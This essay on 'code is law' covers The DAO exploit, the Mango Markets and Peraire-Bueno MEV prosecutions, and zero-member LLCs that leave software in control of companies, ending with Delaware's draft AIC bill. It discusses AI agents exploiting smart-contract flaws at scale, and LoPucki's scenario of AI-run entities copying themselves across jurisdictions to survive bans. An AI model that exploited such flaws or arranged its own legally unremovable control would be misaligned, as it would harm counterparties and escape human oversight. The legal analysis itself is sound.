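A draft from the following month, Lessig's *Cyberspace's Constitution* (2000), lists architecture alongside law, norms and markets as things that regulate behaviour. A town that wants fewer cars in its centre, for example, could fine drivers, encourage people to disapprove of driving, raise the price of parking or install bollards. Software is usually more like a bollard than a fine, because drivers can ignore a fine and argue about it later but can't drive through a bollard.

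Programmers and companies choose how software works, so Lessig wanted citizens to examine those choices and have a say in them rather than accept whatever code does.

### The claim about agreement

The blockchain version of the claim appears in The DAO's terms. According to the fund's website, the smart contract contained the terms, English descriptions were only educational, and in any conflict "The DAO's code controls". A disclaimer on the DAO Wiki allowed tokens to be used only "under the terms of The DAO's smart contract code". When Slock.it proposed that the fund hire it, it included an English explanation "solely for the convenience" of token holders. The binding terms would all be in Solidity, the programming language of Ethereum's smart contracts.

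A serious argument for enforcing such terms as written is that adults can generally choose the terms of their own contracts, and the investors had chosen code. The code was public and would run the same way for everyone. If a judge could replace its result with what the judge thought the parties had meant, the investors would lose that certainty, and anyone who lost money would have a reason to claim a different intention. Courts already enforce contracts that people have signed without reading. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* reasoned similarly when they declined to give traders a check on prices that the traders had chosen to do without.

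On 18 June 2016, the day after the attack began, someone signing as "The Attacker" applied this argument to the theft in an open letter posted online. The writer claimed to have studied the code and found a "feature" that rewarded splitting with extra ether. In the copy posted as *Letter from DAO Attacker*, the writer claimed 3,641,694 ether as rightfully theirs and said a law firm had advised that using an "explicitly coded feature" complied with American law. The writer also threatened legal action and promised cease-and-desist notices to "accomplices" in closing lines preserved in a forum thread called *More than $50 million USD of Ethereum stolen*.

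The letter may be a hoax. Jonathan Toomim, in a reader's comment on Live Bitcoin News' *DAO Attacker Says 3m Ether Loss is Legal*, pointed out that the letter's cryptographic signature was invalid and concluded that an internet troll had probably written it. The exact amount of ether in the letter doesn't show that the attacker wrote it, since anybody could read that amount on the public ledger.

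The letter, whoever wrote it, relies on more than code. The writer called the flaw "intentional", which is a claim about what the programmers meant, and used American law and the threat of lawsuits to try to keep the ether. The argument that whatever code permits is legitimate also works against the attacker, because nothing in Ethereum's software stopped miners from switching to a new version. By that argument, the hard fork was as legitimate as the theft.

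### Objections to code as the whole agreement

The sentence that gave The DAO's code priority was in English, and the code could not make it binding. It had legal force only if contract law let investors agree to it. A court that enforces such a clause is applying the law, including any limits the law puts on agreements.

One of those limits concerns consent. Most of The DAO's investors could not read Solidity, and even the fund's designers had missed the flaw. People also sign contracts they haven't read, but they can ask a lawyer what the contract means, and courts often refuse to enforce a harsh term that a customer had no reason to expect. This objection is weaker for professional traders who write their own software and know that others are looking for flaws in it.

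A program also can't detect the fraud or mistake behind an agreement. If a seller lies about what a smart contract does, the buyer's click is still evidence of agreement, but the buyer has grounds to undo the agreement, and the program receives the same message whether or not the buyer was deceived. Even in *Quoine*, the court let the automated trades stand only after considering the law of mistake.

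People outside a contract may have claims that the parties cannot sign away. Suppose the café is about to go bankrupt and its smart contract automatically pays one supplier everything the café has left. The café and that supplier may have agreed to the code, but the landlord and the baker did not, and bankruptcy law may let them recover some of the money. Tax authorities and prosecutors are in a similar position.

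The most fundamental objection to replacing law with code is that contracts are incomplete. No contract covers everything that might happen, so courts fill the gaps by asking what the parties were trying to do and what is usual in their trade. A program has no gaps of this kind, because it does something with every input, even if it only reports an error, and the result looks the same whether or not anyone anticipated the situation. The DAO's code responded in a definite way to a split that began inside another split, though no investor or programmer had decided that it should. A program can therefore be complete as a set of instructions while leaving out much of what its users would have wanted to settle.

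Some designers have tried to keep the certainty of code while allowing for accidents. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) include a lawyer's explanation of why smart contracts need "escape hatches" and how to build them. Hinkes (2021) uses the term "code deference" for attempts to make code prevail over text, and compares the strategies of two investment DAOs, MetaCartel and The LAO. MetaCartel's version is "qualified". LexDAO (2022), a group of lawyers and programmers, proposed to Wyoming's legislature that a DAO registering as a company should tick a box to show how far its code governs:

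| Option | What it means |
|---|---|
| Presumptive code deference | Software runs nearly everything, and people intervene only in emergencies |
| Qualified code deference | People mostly leave the software alone but update it from time to time |
| Imperfect code deference | A traditional written agreement controls, and smart contracts help with tasks such as voting |

Even the first option leaves room for people to intervene, and it seems to be the most that supporters of code can reasonably ask for. Parties can let a program settle ordinary questions, such as when a payment is due, and a court will usually have no reason to interfere. But the parties cannot make the program the final authority on whether someone committed fraud.

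### United States v. Eisenberg

Avraham Eisenberg tested the argument in a criminal court. Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts, where users could borrow cryptocurrency against their holdings. In October 2022, Eisenberg used two accounts to trade with himself in contracts whose value followed the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought enough MNGO on other exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold. This gave one of his accounts a large profit on paper, and the software let him borrow about $110 million against it, most of what the platform's users had deposited. The price of MNGO then collapsed.

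Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". He returned part of the money after Mango's token holders voted to let him keep the rest and not pursue criminal charges. The vote did not bind prosecutors, who charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. A New York jury convicted him on all three counts in 2024.

On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict, for different reasons on different counts. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong venue, a reason unrelated to code. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little connection between those charges and the district where he was tried. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still prosecute him again on both charges.

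Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false representation. They had argued that borrowing implies a promise to repay. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Subramanian found no evidence that Mango required such a promise. The platform had no terms of service. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could equally have been labelled "access collateral". Prosecutors also argued that Eisenberg had misrepresented his collateral as valuable, but the software had measured its market value itself.

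This part of the ruling comes close to the code defence, because the judge looked at what the platform required of its users instead of what "borrow" normally means. But he did not decide that the code had authorised Eisenberg to keep the money. Fraud without an explicit lie is hard to prove in ordinary markets too. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) discusses Eisenberg's case as one of three recent decisions that show how hard it is to treat trading activity as an implied false statement.

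Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. They pointed to Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum "Health Ratio" until they repaid the loan. They also compared the algorithm to the software that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could pause or change the platform, as they did after the exploit. The comparison with banks is persuasive, since few people would say that tricking a bank's software is lawful merely because the software approved the loan. The user guide is more ambiguous. A court could read it as promises by borrowers or as a description of what the software does to accounts that fall below the minimum. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

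### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from "sandwich bots". These trading programs watch for someone else's pending purchase, buy first to push up the price, and sell at a profit immediately afterwards.

The brothers ran validators, the computers that add blocks to Ethereum's ledger. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to outsource the ordering of transactions to specialised builders. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing and ordering the transactions in a block.) A builder assembles a block and passes it to an intermediary called a relay. The relay first sends the validator only a header, which summarises the block, and releases the full contents after the validator has signed the header. This is supposed to stop validators from rearranging trades after seeing them.

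*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains how the brothers got around it. They placed eight bait transactions, and the bots built trades to exploit them. The brothers' validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking those fields, so the brothers could substitute their own transactions before the block became final. The exchange took about 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot had swapped $2.3 million in dollar-backed tokens for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency, when the brothers interrupted its trades.

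Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with offences including wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) also lists conspiracy to receive stolen property, which other reports of the case omit. In November 2025 the jury could not agree and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial, so the trial did not settle whether the code defence is valid.

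On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges, so there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a *material* misrepresentation, one that could influence the person who receives it. The zeros in the header were false, but Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. The money laundering charge also failed, because it depended on the proceeds of the alleged fraud.

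Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost. But she described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and compared the case to Eisenberg's. Toon reports that cryptocurrency lawyers welcomed her rejection of the prosecution's "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, an advocacy group, had feared that the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators.

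The ruling went against prosecutors but only partly supports the idea that "code is law". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke said that she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She also did not have to decide who owned the $25 million, or whether the bots' operators could recover it in a civil lawsuit, where they might not need to prove that the brothers lied.

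Both judges also treated the absence of written terms as important. If Mango or MEV-Boost had required users to accept terms that prohibited these exploits, prosecutors could have cited a broken promise. Under the strict version of "code is law", such terms would make no difference, because the software would still have permitted everything that Eisenberg and the brothers did.

### When an AI agent finds the flaw or writes the code

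The brothers' exploit took 12 seconds, but prosecutors alleged that they had planned it for months. An AI agent could shorten the planning by reading the code of many smart contracts and testing each for weaknesses. The courts would not keep up, since the case against the brothers lasted two and a half years from indictment to acquittal and concerned a single incident. If an agent took $2,000 from each of a thousand contracts, it would collect $2 million, but few victims would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

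Intent would be harder to prove. Wire fraud requires that a person meant to defraud someone, and prosecutors can't charge the software. Suppose a user who has never heard of Mango tells an agent to earn what it can from price differences between exchanges, and the agent finds and exploits a flaw like Mango's. As in a contract dispute over an agent's mistake, the evidence would mostly be the user's instructions and later conduct. American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but a user who leaves an agent alone because it normally behaves well is not obviously doing that.

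AI agents could make fraud easier to prove in one respect. The relay ignored the false fields in the brothers' header, whereas an agent built on a language model reads its messages and may act on them. If a trader falsely tells such an agent that a token is backed by dollars, and the agent then buys it, the lie has affected the recipient's behaviour. Prosecutors would still need to show that a person was responsible for the lie, which is difficult if another agent made it up during a negotiation.

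AI agents also change the argument about consent. If the café's agent and a supplier's agent write a smart contract, a human might never read it. The claim that both businesses agreed to every consequence of the code would then be less believable than it was for The DAO's investors. But the café's owner could ask a second agent to explain the code and look for flaws, for a fraction of what a human auditor would charge. As this becomes normal, courts may have less sympathy for businesses that say they couldn't understand what they signed.

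The code is easier to check for flaws when there is a statement of what it should do. The two businesses could add a few sentences in English, for example that the contract exists to pay for delivered coffee and that neither side may keep a payment caused by a fault. The agents could compare the code with those sentences before any money moved, and a judge could do the same afterwards.

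## Companies left without human members under existing law

An AI agent can't own the café's money or owe its debts, but a company can do both. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that anyone in the United States can form a company, put a program in charge and then leave. The program would have no rights of its own, but it would decide how to use the company's. If Bayern is right, an AI system can already, in effect, hold property and make contracts without new legislation like the 2026 bills in Delaware and Argentina.

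### The people a company normally needs

An organiser forms an American limited liability company, or LLC, by filing a short document with a state. The owners, called members, run the company themselves or appoint managers. In a corporation, shareholders elect directors, who appoint officers to do the daily work. Both kinds of company need a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for them.

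Of these people, only the members, managers and directors have any power over the company. They can change what it does or close it. The organiser's job ends with the filing, and the registered agent just passes on the papers. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, notes that a Delaware corporation must also have a natural person as its "communications contact", but that this person can be a hired stand-in who doesn't know who the real owner is.

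In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and Islamic endowments, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Bayern's method keeps the legal person but removes the human officeholders. Arbel (2026) proposes an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would depart less from this tradition because humans would own it, although AIs would run it.

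### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed the method after Bitcoin had made it easier for software to pay for things without a bank. It uses an LLC because the members' private contract, called the operating agreement, can replace many of the statutory rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute that several states have adopted with changes. If the café's owner wanted to leave the business to its AI agent, the steps would be:

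1. The owner files a certificate of organisation under section 201 and becomes the company's only member.
2. The owner adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the agent decides. Section 110 of the 2006 text lets the agreement govern "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities".
3. The owner transfers the agent's computers, and any rights in its software, to the company. Section 402 recognises that people can transfer property to an LLC.
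4. The owner withdraws. Section 701 would dissolve the company after 90 consecutive days without members, so the operating agreement has to replace that period with a much longer one.

The company would then own the espresso machine and owe the supplier for the coffee, and the supplier could sue it like any other company. The agent would need to know when to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

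The first and third steps are routine. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz's work suggests a possible objection to the second, that an agreement to follow an algorithm may be too vague for a court to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that a founder can make the agreement as definite as necessary. He also requires that a court be able to verify the program's state or output. This is easy with a vending machine's software, but an agreement to follow a language model would have to specify which copy counts as the agent and whether it is still the same agent after an update.

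Before withdrawing from a Delaware LLC, the founder has to write a right to resign into the LLC agreement. Kentucky Business Entity Law (2025) discusses a case in which a court quoted Delaware's rule that members can't resign before the company is dissolved and wound up unless the agreement allows it.

### Scherer's reply

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that the fourth step fails. He says a company stops being an LLC once its last member leaves, because New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". He also takes the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in charge.

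Bayern answers these points well. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute deals with companies that have no members. Companies have managed other companies for decades, regardless of the pronouns in the statutes. RULLCA and Virginia's statute also let an LLC begin without members, so that lawyers can keep ready-made "shelf" companies for future clients.

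Shelf companies show that an LLC can exist without members, but not that it can do business without them. Under Nevada's statute, in FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*, a company that has started business "must have one or more members", except as the section on dissolution provides.

The outcome depends mostly on how each statute treats a company that has lost all its members. RULLCA's text best supports Bayern's argument. It lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day limit isn't among them. The official comment to the 2013 version also describes the limit as a default rule.

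New York's statute gives Bayern's argument less support. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he quotes its provision for a memberless period of 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". But under that provision the company survives only if, within that period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to the admission of a new member, so the period is a deadline for finding a replacement. A founder could set the deadline a thousand years away, but a judge would have good reason to conclude that the legislature didn't mean to allow a deadline so distant that it has no practical effect.

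Scherer argues more broadly that courts read statutes in light of their purpose and would reject a company with no people in it as absurd. Bayern replies that a judge would want to know what harm the company had done. He imagines a robot that uses an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It isn't clear that anyone has been wronged, or that the seller should get the house back.

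This is a better argument against undoing the sale than against closing the company. A judge could leave the sale alone and still order the company to wind up, perhaps at the request of the state or an unpaid creditor. Bayern points out that winding up can take years, during which the company can still sue and be sued. But it is supposed to spend those years settling its affairs rather than expanding the café business.

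The fourth step therefore has a reasonable chance of working in a state that follows RULLCA closely, but a poor chance in New York. LoPucki agrees with Bayern that algorithms can lawfully control companies, but calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes "questionable".

### Companies that own each other

Bayern's second design avoids leaving a company without members. The founder forms companies A and B, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, because LLC statutes let one company be a member of another. Corporation statutes usually stop a subsidiary from voting its shares in the company that controls it, but a typical LLC statute has no such rule.

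In a third design, the company has many members, but they can't make new decisions. Bayern imagines 1,000 scattered strangers who each accept a small fee to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, and 20 have promised in advance to vote against everything, though eleven would be enough to block a decision. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but usually only if a member asks, and judges rarely agree.

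Two companies that own only each other are the design most likely to survive a legal challenge. LoPucki accepts that this design works under the statutes, and Scherer's argument from definitions doesn't apply to it, though his argument from purpose does. A judge who believes that every LLC should have a person who can control it would have the same objection to the pair as to a company that nobody owns. Courts already disregard some companies as shams, and the pair would be an obvious candidate if the founder had set it up to avoid paying somebody.

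European law is less permissive. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, examines the method under German, Swiss and United Kingdom law. A British company must have at least one director who is a natural person. In Germany, shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let someone legally barred from being a director run the company can be liable to the company for the resulting damage.

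### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

LoPucki extended Bayern's idea to other kinds of company, and the result alarmed him. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the program. The café would not qualify as long as its owner could change the agent's settings.

Bayern thought the method would not work for corporations, because their directors must be natural persons. LoPucki noticed that Delaware requires a board only "except as may be otherwise provided", including in the corporation's founding certificate. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate replaced the board with BA 230 LLC. Delaware accepted the filing, then accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as being in good standing in August 2017. The test shows that a registry will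 record such a corporation, but it is weaker evidence of what a court would decide, because registries do not rule on whether a certificate is valid.

LoPucki's main concern is that such companies would be hard to eliminate. A program can form a new company and copy itself into it faster than a human owner could recruit and assess another manager. When he wrote, Delaware offered to incorporate a business within an hour for $1,000, and other states charged far less for slower service.

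He imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity in one of them has a 10% chance of survival. If it has copies in all ten, an average of one would survive, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This assumes that each jurisdiction decides independently. Legislatures often copy one another, especially after a scandal, and a federal law could cover every American state at once, so the real chance would probably be lower.

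Jurisdictions also have a financial reason not to impose a ban. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, while the law of the place of registration still governs its internal affairs. Governments therefore compete for registrations, and filing fees and franchise taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked his method, but LoPucki replies that founders would then register somewhere else.

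But registering an LLC in another country doesn't protect its local property from creditors. If the LLC runs the café and doesn't pay for its coffee, a local court can still have the espresso machine seized. LoPucki's argument is more convincing for an online business that keeps its money in a private wallet.

### Banks, registries and hired humans

A company that is valid on paper still needs people at banks and registries to deal with it. LoPucki describes work by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues that tested how careful such people are. They sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman opened an account at one of the five largest American banks for a Nevada company whose formation documents did not mention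 him. He supplied only a scan of his driver's licence, which showed an old address.

Even then, the bank had a real person's licence. Since 2018, American banks have also had to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing a company when it first opens an account. An AI-run company could probably hire someone for the role, since LoPucki found a large market in nominee directors who do as they are told, the busiest of whom had each held more than 4,000 directorships. But that person could be questioned, resign or take the company's money. A company that used only cryptocurrency could do without a bank, but would struggle to pay rent or taxes.

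LoPucki expected secrecy about ownership to persist, and cited a forecast of a 1% chance that an American disclosure bill would pass. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so he was largely right about secrecy.

### Gervais and Nay

Gervais and Nay (2023) brought Bayern's idea to a wider audience in the journal *Science*. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI system from operating an LLC. They thought the legal system "may be more ready for AI agents than many believe", and saw an advantage in giving people harmed by an AI system a company to sue. A Vanderbilt Law School article about their work, *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, went further, stating that the legal framework for zero-member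 LLCs "already exists".

Gervais and Nay's version is more accurate. When a statute doesn't mention AI systems, a court has to decide whether the ordinary rules allow the arrangement, and those rules differ between states. Idaho and Utah passed laws against AI personhood in 2022 and 2024, but these don't obviously settle the question either. Under Bayern's method the legal person is the company, so an official could recognise the company without granting personhood to the program that controls it.

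### Laws written for organisations run by code

Some legislatures have passed laws for organisations that use code in their management. Vermont's 2018 law allows an LLC to "provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", and a 2021 Wyoming statute lets a DAO register as an LLC. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said that the two states' laws would serve "almost as safe harbors" for his techniques.

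Wyoming's original statute recognised "algorithmically managed" DAOs. *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster*, in the lawyers' newsletter metalex, complained that the bill never defined algorithmic management and only contrasted it with management by members. The Wyoming Legislature's *SF0068* (2022) dropped the choice between the two and requires a DAO's articles to establish how its members will manage it, including "to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically".

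Under Wyoming's current rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*, a DAO is managed by its "members or the members and any applicable smart contracts". Code can make many of the decisions, such as counting votes and releasing payments, but both options include the members. The smart contracts must also be "capable of being updated, modified or otherwise upgraded", so an organisation with unchangeable code, like the Tornado Cash pools, could not comply. However, the statute doesn't require the members to be human, and LLC law generally lets companies be members. Wyoming law now offers less protection to a memberless company than Bayern expected, but it might still allow two companies to own each other.

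A Wyoming DAO also needs a registered agent in the state. Under the dissolution rules enacted in 2021, a DAO ends if its members vote to close it, if an event specified in its smart contracts occurs, or if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. The one-year rule would end a DAO run by an abandoned program, but not one whose program stays active. Wyoming's ordinary LLC law, which derives from RULLCA, applies wherever the DAO rules don't conflict with it.

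The Marshall Islands adopted a similar system in 2022. According to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*, founders register with MIDAO, a local firm that oversees the registry, and declare whether members or an algorithm will manage the DAO. The law thus kept the algorithm-managed category that Wyoming had just abandoned, which formally gives algorithms a larger role. It also lets a DAO reduce or eliminate the fiduciary duties of loyalty and care that managers normally owe. But the country's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* forms these DAOs as domestic LLCs under a 1996 statute, so the ordinary law on members and winding up still applies by default. The legislature revised the management rules in the *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023*.

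All of these laws were written with blockchains in mind. An AI agent that runs on a rented server and writes emails is not a smart contract in the ordinary sense. A DAO could give such an agent a wallet and write a smart contract that carries out its instructions, but it is unclear whether the agent's decisions would then count as algorithmic management.

### Whether anyone has done it

There is no well-documented case of a company that an AI system has run after its last member left, and no court appears to have ruled on Bayern's method. LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation comes closest to a test, but it tested only the absence of a board. No program was in charge of it, and its founder had not left. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes law students considering whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold a membership interest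 in one. LLC statutes generally define a member as a person, an obstacle that Bayern's method avoids.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. States don't usually collect operating agreements, and an LLC whose founder has left looks the same in the register as any other. Bayern adds that a founder could lie about who the members are, or repair the paperwork if a lawsuit began. A court would probably learn about such a company only after it failed to pay somebody, so the first ruling may be about a debt.

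## The Delaware and Argentine bills for companies run by AI

Bayern's method relies on company statutes written without AI in mind. In 2026, Delaware and Argentina each produced a draft law that deals directly with AI-run companies. Both drafts would require more human involvement than Bayern's method does. Delaware's would let an AI agent manage a company but would require an owner with a duty to keep the company solvent. Argentina's would require human administrators even for its most automated type of company.

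### Who is behind the Delaware draft

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026, would create a new legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would also create a *regulatory sandbox*, a temporary programme in which selected businesses test AICs under state supervision and are exempt from some of the usual rules.

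According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, the proposal came from a state committee that had studied the issue for a year. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban had posted on X that a US state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a dollar-backed token. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

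John Nay, who wrote the *Science* paper with Gervais, is the chief executive of Norm Ai, a private company that sells AI for legal and compliance work. He presented the AIC to the public in July with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. Their article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), discloses that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs". A law that makes AI agents keep records and stay within legal limits could bring such a firm a good deal of business.

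Delaware would gain too. Taxes and fees on companies already supply about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki worried about this financial incentive.

No legislator has introduced the draft. It was still only a proposal on 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, expects the General Assembly to take it up in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer requesting documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His letter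 can't block a state bill, though Congress could pass a federal law that overrides one.

### Getting into the sandbox

Founders of an ordinary company only have to file the right document, but the founder of an AIC would first need permission from a committee with ten voting members. They include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, the chair of its AI Commission, and outside lawyers and AI specialists. The Secretary of State, who is promoting AICs, would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, run the programme day to day (or choose someone to do so) and set the minimum capital for each AIC. These powers would give the Secretary more influence than anyone else over how strictly the state supervises AICs.

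Applicants would have to describe the test, its risks to the public and their plan for ending it, and swear that they can shut the AI agent down. They could ask for exemptions from any state law, regulation or licence, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it. Criminal and consumer protection law would continue to apply, and participants could still owe civil damages. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, could not predict which exemptions businesses would want: "We'll find out when people apply". Nobody could appeal the decision to admit or reject an applicant.

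AICs could not engage in banking. They could test their services only on *counterparties*, which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. An AIC could supply coffee to a hotel company, for example, but could not sell a cup to a hotel guest. It is less clear whether an AIC could hire an employee or buy beans from a farmer who had not formed a company.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC would have to disclose:

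- who its owner is, and its registration number
- that the owner has some protection from liability
- that Delaware does not endorse the test, and when the test will end
- where to complain
- that any dispute over the transaction will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox itself 30 months. The committee would have six months after the last test to publish its final report, but the whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment. If the last test ended late in the programme, the report would be due after the Act had expired, and legislators would have to decide without it whether to extend the Act. They may therefore not have the "full record for deciding how to legislate" that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write the sandbox would leave them.

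The public would see little in the meantime, because the draft exempts the records that participants give the state from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. Quinn says this raises questions about transparency and accountability. Some secrecy is defensible, since the draft counts everything an AI agent receives or produces as a record, including customers' data and trade secrets. But a blanket exemption would also cover complaints, so a hotel considering a contract with an AIC could not look up whether the AIC had let down other customers unless the committee chose to publish that information.

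### Founding and managing an AIC

Suppose the committee has admitted the café. Its owner can't personally be the AIC's member, because the company-law half of the draft allows individuals but the sandbox half admits only Delaware entities. So the owner forms an ordinary Delaware LLC, which applies and becomes the AIC's only member.

Under sections 81-111 and 81-201, the future member signs a certificate of formation under penalty of perjury. The certificate names the company and its member, describes the business, and states that an AI agent manages the company. The company comes into existence when the certificate takes effect. The café's agent could write this document and perhaps send it, but the member or someone the member has authorised has to sign it. The agent can therefore perform most of the founding act, while the authority for it comes from the member, the committee and the legislature.

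From then on, the AI agent runs the company. Section 81-301 calls it "an agent of the AIC", which departs from the American Law Institute's position that programs are only instruments. A court could then ask whether the AI had exceeded its authority, as it would with a human manager. The draft includes AI agents in its definition of "person", but only where a provision concerns the manager, and it doesn't let them own anything.

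The operating agreement binds the AI agent, but only the company and its member can enforce it. In most companies, the managers owe duties of loyalty and care. The draft instead imposes these duties on the AIC's member, the only participant besides the company that could pay damages for breaching them.

The agreement must also summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The member can update the model without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. The agent in charge is whichever one the member has designated, which avoids a difficulty with Bayern's method, which requires specifying in advance which copy or version of a program is in charge. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and designate a new one within 30 days.

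The manager must document "any action" in a signed record, which, read literally, includes every email and price check. The member must keep these records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. A judge would have far more evidence than in most contract disputes. But the agent's log of its own actions could be incomplete or wrong, so bank statements and the other side's messages would still matter.

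Under section 81-702, only the member may bring an action to enforce the company's rights. The agent could draft the complaint, but the member would have to decide to file it. The public descriptions omit this limit. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction".

### What an AIC knows and intends

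The majority in *Quoine* decided what a trading program's owner knew by asking what its programmer knew. That approach helps little when nobody chose a language model's output. Section 81-103 would let a court skip that inquiry by presuming that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

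If the supplier's software offers a sixty-kilo sack of coffee for the price of one kilo and the café's AIC accepts, the supplier no longer has to find a human who noticed the error. It can argue that a model familiar with coffee prices could have detected the mistake. The AIC would then have to show that its agent could not have done so, perhaps by rerunning the same model on the same messages.

The presumption could reach much further than its drafters intended. A large language model can derive an enormous number of facts when asked the right question. It might be able to infer from published accounts that a customer is close to bankruptcy, even if it had no reason to consider this when it made the sale. Human managers also fail to connect things they know, and the law doesn't usually treat them as having drawn every possible conclusion. The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut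 the presumption, so judges would have to work out a sensible limit.

The presumption covers the agent and the AIC but not the member, whose liability for fraud or illegality depends on its own conduct and on what it knew or should have known.

### Who pays when an AIC breaks a contract

An AIC's debts belong to the AIC. In exchange for that protection, the member must keep it *adequately capitalised*, which has five parts. The AIC must:

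1. be able to continue as a going concern
2. have enough capital for its type of business
3. be able to pay its debts as they fall due
4. have total assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State
5. hold at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities.

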